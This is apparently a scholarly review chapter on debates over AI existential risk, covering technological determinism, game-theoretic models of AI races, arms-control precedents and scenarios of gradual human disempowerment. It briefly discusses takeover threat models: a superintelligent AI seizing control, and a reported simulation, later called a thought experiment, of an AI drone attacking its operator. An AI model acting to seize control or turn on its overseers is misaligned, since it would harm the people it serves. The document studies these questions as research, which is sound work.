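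It's hard to see how anyone could recommend differential development and also believe that nobody steers technology. Cremer and Kemp don't quite accuse its supporters of that, but they ask how anyone could know, years or decades ahead, which of two technologies that don't exist yet will prove more dangerous. They also ask how governments that supposedly can't enforce a simple ban could fine-tune the speed of many connected technologies worldwide. The second question seems to me harder to answer, because slowing a technology by a chosen amount requires most of the same inspectors and penalties as stopping it.

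On the same numbers, the two policies seem less opposed than either side implies. A ten-year moratorium on the dangerous technology would delay its arrival to year twenty, five years after the defence, so the gap in protection would vanish. A moratorium is a strong form of the slowing that differential development calls for. Cremer and Kemp's complaint is then best read as being that writers who in principle endorse both slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up defences mostly recommend the speeding up.

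Choosing which technologies to speed up is also difficult. The usual example of a protective technology is aligned AI, meaning AI whose goals match those of its users or of humanity. But researchers may need advanced models to learn how to align them, and a better-aligned model is also a more useful product. A policy meant to steer technological development could therefore end up recommending what AI companies were already doing.

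Cremer and Kemp wonder whether the field's determinists think nobody can stop a technology or would rather nobody did. They point out that researchers on existential risk are often willing to halt gain-of-function experiments, which make a pathogen more infectious or deadly in order to study it, but are less willing to halt AI. This could be because bans are more feasible in biology, but Cremer and Kemp had seen no convincing argument for that. They suspect that researchers want AI because it, unlike gain-of-function research, is central to the techno-utopian future.

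There is a reasonable case for the explanation they reject. Public agencies pay for much of the riskiest research on pathogens and could stop, while private companies pay for AI and expect to profit greatly from it. The observation also appears only in a footnote to their chapter, with no count of how many authors take each position.

One way to separate the two explanations is to ask people who call a halt unrealistic whether they would want it if it were realistic. Some have already answered in print. Bostrom and van der Merwe called stopping technological development "hardly realistic" but added that it would do enough damage to be a catastrophe in its own right, so they object partly because they would not want it. Ord lists a world that had "completely renounce[d] further technological progress" among the dystopias people might wrongly desire. Neither answer settles what they would think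 of banning a single technology, which is a much smaller step than giving up progress.

The contrast with biology has also weakened since Cremer and Kemp described it. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. MIRI now wants a halt with no end date, so critics who repeat the charge today need to specify which part of the field they mean.

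### Neither salvation nor apocalypse

Cremer and Kemp want the field to assess risk better. In *Calamity Theory*, Woods and Schuster (2021) object to the field's idea of what a human being is. They also criticise it for ignoring how much more danger some communities face than others. Their short book deals mainly with Bostrom.

In their chapter *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, Schuster and Woods complain that nobody in the field has discussed the word "existential". For philosophers such as Simone de Beauvoir and Frantz Fanon, to exist is to live in a particular body, among other people, without guarantees. On this view, people are always at risk, some more than others, and they care for one another because they share that fragility. Schuster and Woods think Bostrom treats fragility as a defect for technology to remove. On their reading, he wants to keep humanity safe so that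 something less mortal can replace it, which would "de-existentialize" the people he set out to protect.

The proposed solution matters for agency because it determines who has to act. A superintelligence that outgrows human weakness depends on the people who build it, but nurses, neighbours and voters also matter if the solution is for people to look after each other better. Schuster and Woods say that care and cooperation, along with some technology, have already made recent disasters more survivable, and that people can keep improving them "without veering toward either salvation or apocalypse".

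Schuster and Woods also bring a human agent back into the field's most famous story. In Bostrom's thought experiment, an AI system told to make as many paper clips as possible turns everything on Earth into paper clips, including people. They ask who would write such a program, and call the idea "a capitalist fever dream". The question is a good one, although Bostrom uses the story to show that a designer could do enormous harm with a harmless-looking goal, not to predict an event. The mistake in the story is the designer's, but the telling moves on to the machine so quickly that people forget the designer.

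The chapter is less helpful on how people might decide together. It calls for new kinds of democracy, collective decisions on a planetary scale and perhaps a planetary government, but admits that "we still have to invent what this will look like". It rightly says that surveillance by a benevolent authority would create its own dangers. But a government that wanted to prevent a catastrophe would find more guidance in MIRI's publications, which at least describe an agreement that states could sign.

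### What the studies of texts found

Several researchers have tried to examine the texts more systematically. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three camps in the debate about AI, using one manifesto-like document for each. MIRI's *The Problem* represented those who fear extinction. The investor Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) represented accelerationists, who want to remove obstacles to AI. The Distributed AI Research Institute's (DAIR) 2022 research philosophy represented critics of the harm AI does now. Oldenburg and Papyshev examined each document's vision of the future, view of society and account of science, and whether it presented AI's development as inevitable or as something people can shape.

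Oldenburg and Papyshev find determinism in the accounts of MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR. They call MIRI's account "explicitly fatalistic" because it treats catastrophe as virtually certain without drastic action. Andreessen says he rejects determinism, but he presents free markets as the only way to achieve prosperity. DAIR also rejects determinism and asserts a right to refuse to build harmful systems, yet it expects AI to go on entrenching inequality unless communities resist. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that each camp regards the future as settled if nobody adopts that camp's remedy.

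The last clause undercuts much of the finding. Warning that something will happen unless people act is not determinism, because the warning assumes they can prevent it. A fatalist would think every remedy useless, and none of these writers does. Andreessen wouldn't need a manifesto against regulators if he thought they were powerless to stop progress. DAIR gives an ordinary structural explanation, in which funding and institutions push AI in one direction and people acting together can push it in another.

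Oldenburg and Papyshev are more convincing when they describe how each text narrows the choice of remedy. All three texts rely on what the critics call "critical juncture logic", in which the outcome depends on one radical intervention. MIRI wants a global "off switch" for the development of superintelligence, Andreessen wants freedom from regulation, and DAIR wants power to move to marginalised communities. None of them offers much encouragement to someone who favours stricter liability laws or compulsory safety tests. This limits how readers see their options, though it is a milder effect than fatalism.

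Three documents can't show how common any of this is, and Oldenburg and Papyshev present their study as a snapshot. They also argue that similar assumptions have entered law and government policy, though they say it is unclear how. They mention an earlier comparison, by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, but none was writing about the apocalypse, which suggests that people can describe AI as inevitable without discussing extinction.

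*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review from Karlsruhe, is much broader in scope. The three reviewers searched two large academic databases, Scopus and Web of Science, in September 2024. They found 233 entries on AI and existential risk, and kept 81 papers after removing duplicates and those that didn't fit. At least two reviewers read each paper. They recorded its definition of AI, its treatment of time and probability, and the material, economic and institutional conditions it discussed.

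On the last point, they report that "almost no contribution" dealt adequately with such conditions as investment, chips, data centres and regulation. AI appeared instead as an autonomous agent whose abilities simply kept growing. One author in the sample described the creation of a capable AI as the start of "an inexorable process of increases in that intelligence". There were a few exceptions. One paper likened runaway AI to the corporate market, which already manipulates people in pursuit of a return on capital. Another linked the chance of a breakthrough to the number of researchers working on AI, which depends on what people decide to fund.

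This review is the best evidence that the charge fits a body of work rather than a few famous quotations, but it has weaknesses. The reviewers searched for phrases such as "rogue AI", "uncontrollable AI" and "human extinction", so they would have missed a paper about governing AI companies that used none of them. They acknowledge that the databases don't include every scientific view, and they deliberately left out the books, blogs and reports where much of the field makes its policy proposals. They also give their main findings as "many papers" or "almost no contribution", without counts, so a reader can't tell whether the exceptions were three papers or ten.

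Leaving something out is also different from denying it. A paper on whether trained systems would seek power may not need to discuss chip factories, just as a paper on how tumours spread does not need to discuss cigarette advertising. The omission becomes serious when an author predicts when something will happen. Leonard Dung, a philosopher in the sample, argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. That date depends on how much companies invest and what governments allow, so any argument for it has to make assumptions about both, stated or not.

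Bareis and colleagues also complain that precise probabilities make authors look like experts and amount to a call for action. If a paper claims that some measure would cut the risk by a certain percentage, readers will feel that somebody ought to adopt it. That may be a fair worry about false precision. But a text that presses people to act can't easily persuade them that they have no power to act, so critics who make both complaints need to say which texts each complaint applies to.

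Other critics apply a test from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas to warnings of extinction. He held that a speaker who wants to reach an understanding, rather than just get their way, claims that what they say is true, that they mean it, and that it is right by the norms of the situation. On these three grounds, the critics doubt that a machine could surpass human intelligence, point out that some of the people giving the warnings would profit from building one, and object to governments that treat a race to build one as inevitable. Only the last objection is about agency. Sincere speakers can fail to mention who is acting as easily as cynical ones, and showing that superintelligence is impossible would not tell us who is trying to build it.

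The AlgorithmWatch paper has the narrowest evidence base of all. It is a position paper, and its section on determinism relies mainly on a blog post by Sam Altman and one essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse. Even that essay only partly supports the charge of determinism. Loi and colleagues quote its statement that "some solutions need to be started well in advance", which is advice to act early. MacAskill and Moorhouse do seem to treat very powerful AI as the likely future, and to ask how people should prepare for it rather than whether they want it, but any determinism in this is about the technology and not about how things turn out.

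### Warnings that ask for a treaty

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is the clearest test of whether frightening texts are fatalistic, because it argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. But the book proposes an international treaty to stop companies and states from building it, with monitoring of the advanced chips they would need. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to do together what no company can usefully do alone, which is close to the textbook case of collective agency.

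Their institute, MIRI, takes the same position in *The Problem*, which calls for an off switch that would let governments halt the development of superintelligence worldwide. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge this and describe the doom in MIRI's account as still preventable through political will and global cooperation, but they nevertheless classify the document as determinist.

A broader coalition signed the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The second condition gives ordinary citizens something like a veto, because the ban would stay in place until the public agreed, even if every expert were satisfied. The charge that only a few experts can act therefore does not fit the statement.

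Critics could fairly answer that demanding a treaty is easy for a writer who expects no government to sign it. They could add that Yudkowsky and Soares still allow only two outcomes. Either nobody builds superintelligence or everyone dies, which leaves little room for a world that survives with partial safeguards and some bad accidents. Both points have some force, but neither shows that the book treats building superintelligence as inevitable.

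The prediction that somebody will build a dangerous technology is separate from the prediction that disaster will follow if they do. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain about the second but insist that building the technology is a choice. Bostrom and Ord mostly expect powerful technologies to arrive, and think the outcome depends on how well people have prepared. Cremer and Kemp's argument is about the first prediction, so it applies to much of Bostrom's work, the policy advice in *The Precipice*, and politicians and company leaders who talk about a race that has already begun. It applies poorly to MIRI, whose writers are the most frightening in this literature but among the least deterministic about technology.

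The critics' reading does not fully fit even Bostrom. In his 2002 paper, he imagined a state that developed world-destroying nanotechnology outside any international treaty, and argued that "the mere decision to go forward with development" should count as an act of aggression. Because he used this argument to justify a pre-emptive attack, Cremer and Kemp quote the passage as a warning about where such thinking could lead. That use is alarming, but the passage also describes a dangerous technology that exists because a government decided to develop it.

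The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement is the hardest text to judge. Altman signed it while his company was trying to build AGI, as did researchers who thought companies should slow down. They could all sign because it didn't specify who was creating the risk or what anyone should stop doing. A version that named the companies and asked them to stop would have met the critics' objection, but Altman almost certainly wouldn't have signed it.

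## Whether competition makes dangerous technology inevitable

Some writers describe dangerous technology as inevitable because they believe it is. If they are right, critics such as Cremer and Kemp are objecting to an accurate description. Two theories support the claim of inevitability. Nick Bostrom conjectured that a civilisation that keeps inventing will eventually gain every important basic capability that technology makes possible. Allan Dafoe explained how rivalry could push societies towards particular technologies regardless of what their members wanted.

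### The completion conjecture

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, proposed the technological completion conjecture. It holds that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", civilisation will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". The conjecture covers only "important basic" capabilities, such as powered flight, so the lack of a particular machine, such as an airliner with triangular windows, doesn't refute it. A looser version, in the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, covers every capability that the laws of physics allow, under the same condition.

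Because the conjecture is conditional, a society could still escape the outcome by giving up research altogether or by collapsing. But the conjecture rules out permanent selective restraint, in which a civilisation renounces one important capability for ever and goes on inventing everything else. Bostrom acknowledged that such restraint could happen and would prove him wrong. He would also be wrong if some possible technology were too difficult for anyone ever to develop.

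The conjecture has no timescale, which limits its use in policy. Suppose a ban on some technology has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year. It has a 61 per cent chance of lasting fifty years and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting five hundred. Bostrom would almost certainly be right eventually, but the ban would probably have protected people for two generations, giving them time to build defences. The lack of a timescale also means that fifty years of successful restraint can't refute him. Anyone deciding what to do about AI this decade needs to know how strongly competition drives development in the short run, which the conjecture doesn't cover.

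### Selection by competition

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), Dafoe tried to defend an idea that scholars of technology mostly used as an insult. He took the 20 references that Google Scholar ranked highest for "technological determinism" in each of three leading journals. Of these 60 references, 25 gave an explicit verdict on the idea, and 19 of those (76 per cent) were critical. The count is small and measures only attitudes within one discipline, but it explains why he thought the idea needed a defence.

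Dafoe begins his defence by arguing that what historians see depends on the scale they study. Those who study one laboratory or design meeting find people arguing, compromising and choosing for many reasons. Those who study a whole continent over several centuries see much less variety, because most societies end up with similar weapons and factories. Dafoe thinks both observations can be correct. He connects them through a mechanism similar to natural selection, which he calls military-economic adaptationism. Communities adopt technologies freely, but some technologies make a community richer or stronger than its neighbours, who then copy them, fall behind or lose their independence. He presents this as a special case of a broader selection theory that is also compatible with accounts that stress social choice.

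Japan is a good illustration. For more than two centuries the Tokugawa rulers kept the country at peace and largely closed to foreigners, and its firearms hardly improved. American warships, some of them steam-powered, arrived in 1853. By the 1870s a new government had abolished the privileges of the samurai and was building railways, shipyards and a conscript army. Many Japanese people resisted these changes, and some samurai took up arms, but they lost.

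Competition pushes rivals to adopt a dangerous technology only where the technology gives a real advantage, rivals can exploit it, and no higher authority stops them. People can change the last two conditions. Trade sanctions and alliances are part of the environment in which rivals compete, so they help determine what selection favours.

Selection among societies also fails to guard against technologies that could kill everyone. When a society makes a mistake that hurts mainly itself, selection removes it and the survivors learn from its example. A mistake that killed everyone would leave no survivors to benefit from having avoided it. Competition might therefore push societies towards such a technology without the correction that usually follows a bad adaptation.

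### A model of a race to build AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how much caution competitors give up, which Dafoe's theory doesn't specify. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

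A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all n teams have settled on the same safety level s, and one considers cutting its level by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, the teams choose complete safety.

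When two teams are bitter enemies (e = 1) and µ = 1, safety is one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five such teams, the chance rises to 80 per cent. If there are only two teams and their enmity is halved, the chance falls to zero.

More surprisingly, knowledge usually makes the race more dangerous. The table applies the model's formulas to two teams.

| Importance of skill (µ) | Enmity (e) | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If each knows both |
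|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks the weaker it is, because a weak team can't expect to win by skill. When every capability is public, the leader takes risks if the runner-up is close behind. Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. But when skill counts for little and enmity is moderate, as in the last row, making every capability public is safer than letting each team know only its own.

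Adding teams usually increases the risk too, except when µ is high and each team knows only its own capability. For teams with that knowledge and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 per cent at µ = 1, but lowers it from 3 to about 1 per cent at µ = 5. At µ = 5 only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

One result supports the case for racing. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, so a team far enough ahead can be completely safe. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly argued in 2024 that the United States should build a lead over China that it could "cash in" for extra safety work when the technology became dangerous.

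In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that this would work. The United States would have to pull ahead without provoking China into a preventive war, and then want to use its lead to work on safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little interest in safety. The lead might also be hard to keep. Two critics of the race metaphor pointed out in Lawfare that rivals quickly copy and reverse-engineer AI, so racing ahead often speeds up their progress too.

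The model leaves out teams that hate each other enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's victory (an e above 1). It also does not let any team decline to build the AI, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could merge or agree to depart from the equilibrium.

### When fear of catastrophe changes the game

In a game with made-up payoffs, two states each choose whether to race or hold back, and both believe that a race could end in catastrophe.

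| What a state does | Its payoff if racing is safe | Its payoff if any race costs both sides 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Races alone | 5 | 3 |
| Holds back, and so does its rival | 4 | 4 |
| Races, and so does its rival | 2 | 0 |
| Holds back while its rival races | 0 | −2 |

If racing is safe, a state that races gets a payoff of 5 instead of 4 when its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 when its rival races. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had held back. People usually have this prisoner's dilemma in mind when they say that a country has to build something because its rivals will.

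Now suppose that both states believe any race might end in a catastrophe, and that this risk makes every outcome involving a race worse for each of them by 2 on average. Racing alone is then worse than joint restraint. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 4p − 2(1 − p), or 6p − 2, and racing is worth 3p. Restraint is the better choice if p is more than two-thirds. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side prefers restraint if it is confident enough that the other will hold back too.

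Belief in catastrophe has therefore given the states a new option. Critics of apocalyptic framing tend to expect that such a belief will instead make people feel they have no choice.

However, both states must share the belief. If only one fears a catastrophe, the other still faces the payoffs of the safe race, so it will race. The frightened state would then get −2 by holding back and 0 by racing, so it races too.

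The more each side fears a catastrophe, the less confident it needs to be that its rival will hold back, but it always needs some confidence. If the expected loss is L, restraint is the better choice when that confidence, p, is more than 2/(1 + L), so a loss of 9 lowers the threshold to 20 per cent. Against a rival that is certain to race, racing is still the better choice, because the catastrophe threatens both states anyway. That changes if a second racer adds enough danger. If the expected loss were 2 with one racer but more than 4 with two, each state would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

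Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the United States and China are in an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma, because even the winner of a race to superintelligence might well end up worse off than if nobody had raced. They start from what advocates of racing already believe, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. If so, a rival would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat any army would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own democracy.

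Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs are 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a joint race and 0 for restraint against a racer. (Their printed table gives the column player's payoff first.) With these payoffs, restraint has the higher expected payoff if the probability that the rival holds back is above one-ninth, far less than the two-thirds in the earlier example. This is why they think inspections could be quite unreliable and still be good enough.

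But they chose the numbers for illustration, and one of their own examples has the opposite result. In it, an American government thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. It also thinks China is 20 per cent likely to build one if America doesn't, which it considers as bad as losing control. So it goes ahead, despite what it believes is a one-in-ten risk to human survival.

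Overconfidence could have the same effect. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, argued in *Time* in 2023 that AI was more like a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore, than like an arms race. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person reasons that Bob might sprint, and that they can sprint more carefully than he can. A government that believes its own engineers can race more safely than a rival's will barely count the risk of catastrophe when it estimates what it would gain by racing alone.

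Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculated how bad a catastrophe would have to seem for states to pause instead of racing. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and that pausing carries none, and they set the value of winning safely at 1. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with only a little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give two thresholds. If both states put the harm of a catastrophe below about 1.6, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game, in which each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 8.9, each does best to pause even if the other races. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

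When one competitor is ahead, another outcome is possible, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. The leader pauses because it fears a disaster and is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees its only chance to overtake.

Human extinction seems worse than a loss of nine times the prize. But governments act on what they believe, and the evidence that they take the danger more seriously than before consists mainly of open letters, opinion polls, a summit declaration and new safety institutes. None of these shows that a president would give up a lead. Roussel and colleagues also treat each state as a single actor making one decision, and admit that a party facing an election may care more about the next four years. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the statement calling for a ban on superintelligence.

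### What states have given up

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Grace listed valuable or powerful technologies that people had slowed or abandoned, including vaccines against strep A, human cloning and gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, argued in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate how common technological restraint is, partly because a technology that nobody built is easy to miss.

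Weather weapons are one example. From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail to make it rain on North Vietnamese supply routes. In 1976 the United Nations General Assembly approved the ENMOD convention, which prohibits hostile environmental modification with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. No serious breach has come to light. But nobody was sure that the rainmaking had achieved much, so states gave up little by accepting the ban. Dafoe's theory would also predict this restraint, since it holds that competition selects only technologies that bring an advantage.

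Germ weapons were a harder test. Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, before any treaty required it, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed, then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. Soviet authorities blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. The treaty did not provide for inspections, which might have revealed it sooner.

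Both sides of the argument can use this case. The Soviet Union cheated on the ban for almost two decades, as a sceptic about AI treaties would fear. But the United States did not restart its programme and lost no war as a result, so competition did not force every great power to have the weapon. The United States gave up little by holding back, because it had nuclear weapons. Ken Alibek, a former senior official of the Soviet programme, later recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too, a mistake that is enough to start a race in an assurance game.

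The Montreal Protocol restricted products that companies were selling at a profit. By 1987 DuPont, the largest maker of the ozone-destroying gases called CFCs, had come to support international controls, partly because it expected to sell substitutes. The treaty restricted trade in the controlled substances with countries that stayed outside it, and a later fund paid poorer countries to switch. These measures made joining the better choice for almost every government. Compliance was also easy to check. When factories in eastern China started using a banned gas again in the 2010s, scientists detected the rising emissions in air samples, and the emissions then fell.

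Lists of successful restraint are also prone to selection bias. People who look for examples will tend to find cases where stopping required little sacrifice, and some of these may seem more successful than they were because violations were kept secret. A fair list would include cases where restraint failed, such as the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 scientific advisers urged the American government not to develop it, but President Truman went ahead, and within six years both superpowers had tested one. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. If he was right, the Soviet Union would have continued its program even if the United States had stopped.

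None of the successful cases closely resembles AI, which generates large revenues and may provide military advantages. AI also has no obvious substitute, unless narrower AI systems could provide most of the benefits of a superintelligence. The nearest parallel may be the hydrogen bomb, but its builders didn't expect it to escape their control.

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe offer a more useful way to compare the cases, which Katzke and Futerman adopt. Arms control is most likely to work when inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology isn't widely used in the economy and the armed forces. Otherwise inspectors see either too little to detect cheating or so much that they learn other secrets. A laboratory that grows anthrax for a weapon looks much like one that grows it for a vaccine, which helps explain why nobody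 caught the Soviet programme through inspections.

AI in general fails on both counts. But Katzke and Futerman think that a project to build superintelligence would be much easier to control, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites could see, and no economy would depend on a system that didn't exist yet. Rendall and colleagues warn that, in the long run, better algorithms will probably let people build it on widely available hardware. If both are right, a ban could work for some years and then become steadily harder to enforce, much like the imaginary ban with a yearly chance of failure.

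### Is there a race?

If the contest is an assurance game, the outcome depends partly on what each side believes about the other, so describing it as a race could help to start one. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned that such talk might raise the risk of conflict and encourage developers to cut corners on safety, even without an actual race. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh went further and concluded that the story of China racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

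Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) gives examples of how companies have used the story of a race with China. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's advice to the Trump administration mentioned China more than thirty times, including in support of looser copyright rules.

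Some people who feared a catastrophe spread the story too. According to Transformer, whose main funder is a foundation concerned with catastrophic risk, researchers from that community helped shape the Biden administration's controls on chip exports. Those controls were based partly on the idea that AGI might arrive soon and give whoever built it first a lasting advantage.

A company's financial interest in a story doesn't make it false, so the argument depends on what China is doing. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that Beijing was not racing towards AGI. They wrote that it had not made AGI a national target and that most of its influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent. They found that the government was concentrating instead on spreading AI through the economy. Transformer adds that China's main AI plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and that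 the state has not pooled its computing power, as a serious national project would require. These accounts are not independent, because Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-authored the research behind Transformer's article.

However, Roussel and colleagues mention that the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers, slowed only by money and physics. Official documents are also poor evidence of what a government does in secret, as the Soviet germ programme showed. The lack of pooled computing power is better evidence, because pooling would be much harder to hide.

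Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke agree with Ferguson that companies are racing, but they think the companies in the race are American. This affects whether the race is inevitable, because a government can regulate companies on its own territory without first winning a foreign power's trust. Whether it is willing to do so depends partly on what it expects that power to do. With the payoffs used earlier, an official who thought China 80 per cent likely to hold back would favour restraint, while one who thought it 50 per cent likely would favour racing, even if both feared a catastrophe equally.

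Chinese officials have to make the same guess about America. In the summer of 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks, an American analyst, was at a conference in Shanghai that week. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant there said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

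## Scenarios of gradual loss of control and the people missing from them

Some researchers think humanity could lose control of its future by gradually handing work and decisions to machines, without the victory or disaster that most people imagine ending a race to build AI. Their scenarios include the companies, voters and governments that critics had found missing from earlier accounts, but one recent critic objects that the people in these scenarios barely resist.

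### From takeover to drift

In the older view, an existential catastrophe is what Toby Ord called "a single decisive event", and the usual example is a superintelligent system that seizes control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis. She thinks it has encouraged researchers to study extinction separately from harms such as surveillance, disinformation and job losses. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, for example, told CNN in 2023 that the ethical concerns of Timnit Gebru, who had also worked at Google, were not "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh objects that hardly anyone had asked whether such harms could add up to an existential one, as small emissions of carbon dioxide add up to climate change.

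Krueger also compared AI to climate change when he argued that most existential risk from AI is structural. He found structural causes even in Eliezer Yudkowsky's stories of sudden doom, in which teams caught in a race persuade themselves to cut corners.

In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kilian (2024) blames vivid stories for the neglect of slower dangers. In May 2023 an American air force colonel described a simulation in which an AI drone attacked its own operator for getting in its way. The story spread widely before the air force explained that he had been describing a thought experiment.

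Kilian sorts structural risks by which cause comes first. With "antecedent structural causes", existing pressures or customs make AI more dangerous. For example, developers might publish a powerful model in full because their profession values openness. With "antecedent AI system causes", the technology comes first and changes society, as when recommendation algorithms gradually shift what people want to watch and believe. In "deleterious feedback loops", the last category, causes keep reinforcing each other. American restrictions on chip sales to China, for instance, created a black market and sped up Chinese chipmaking, and both gave the two governments more reason to distrust each other.

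Kilian admits that deciding what came first is a chicken-and-egg problem. The categories are most useful for finding places to intervene, because every example includes people who could have acted differently, such as the officials who wrote the chip rules.

### An economy, a culture and a state that don't need people

Krueger later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) with Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and three others. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served human interests reasonably well because they depended on people taking part. Even if no AI system rebels, machines that do the same jobs better and more cheaply would remove that dependence, and with it much of the pressure on institutions to treat people well.

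Companies need workers, and the workers' wages make them customers. A firm that keeps people on when AI is cheaper loses business to firms that replace them. People lose their wages, and as AI takes over decisions about what to invest in and buy, they also lose their influence over what the economy produces.

In *Also very rough response*, part of an online exchange with a critic, Kulveit replied that people could live on shares, or on taxes paid by AI companies, only if the state were willing to enforce ownership rights and taxes. People already depend on the state to protect their savings, but someone who loses their savings today can usually go back to work.

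Culture has had a similar safeguard, because beliefs that stopped people from working would have weakened the society that adopted them. If AI did the work, such beliefs could spread without making anyone poorer. AI systems would also write more of what people read and become people's companions. Kulveit thinks this could influence people even if the AI systems had no money. His example is anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan, which he says influence right-wing discussion on American Twitter and even Elon Musk's opinions, though Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people running them.

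Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, so they have to listen to citizens. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies and used AI for its policing would have less reason to listen. Kulveit compares the politicians in such a state to the British monarch. Officials still collect customs duties in the King's name, but he has little say over the rates or how the money is spent.

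The argument depends on these changes reinforcing each other. Suppose voters asked their government for a law to protect human jobs. The companies that profited from replacing workers would have the money to lobby against it and the means to influence what voters thought of it. If they won, they would replace more workers and have more to spend on the next campaign. One of Kulveit's co-authors said he was most worried by a version in which people came to believe that handing power to AI quickly was a good thing.

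In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson praised the paper's point about culture and its attention to competition, but wondered why the feedback wouldn't work the other way. People control the economy, culture and state now, so each could help them keep control of the others. The answer has to be that competition between firms or states pushes all three in the same direction. Davidson accepted that it might, but thought the result would be dangerous mainly if people handed power to AI systems with bad goals.

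He also asked why political leaders wouldn't see what was coming and change the goals of their governments' AI. Kulveit doubted that leaders have that much control over their institutions, since the person nominally in charge is often more like the institution's servant. A co-author added that a leader might knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting AI take over afterwards. In that case, everyone else's disempowerment would result partly from the choice of an identifiable person.

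### The perfect storm

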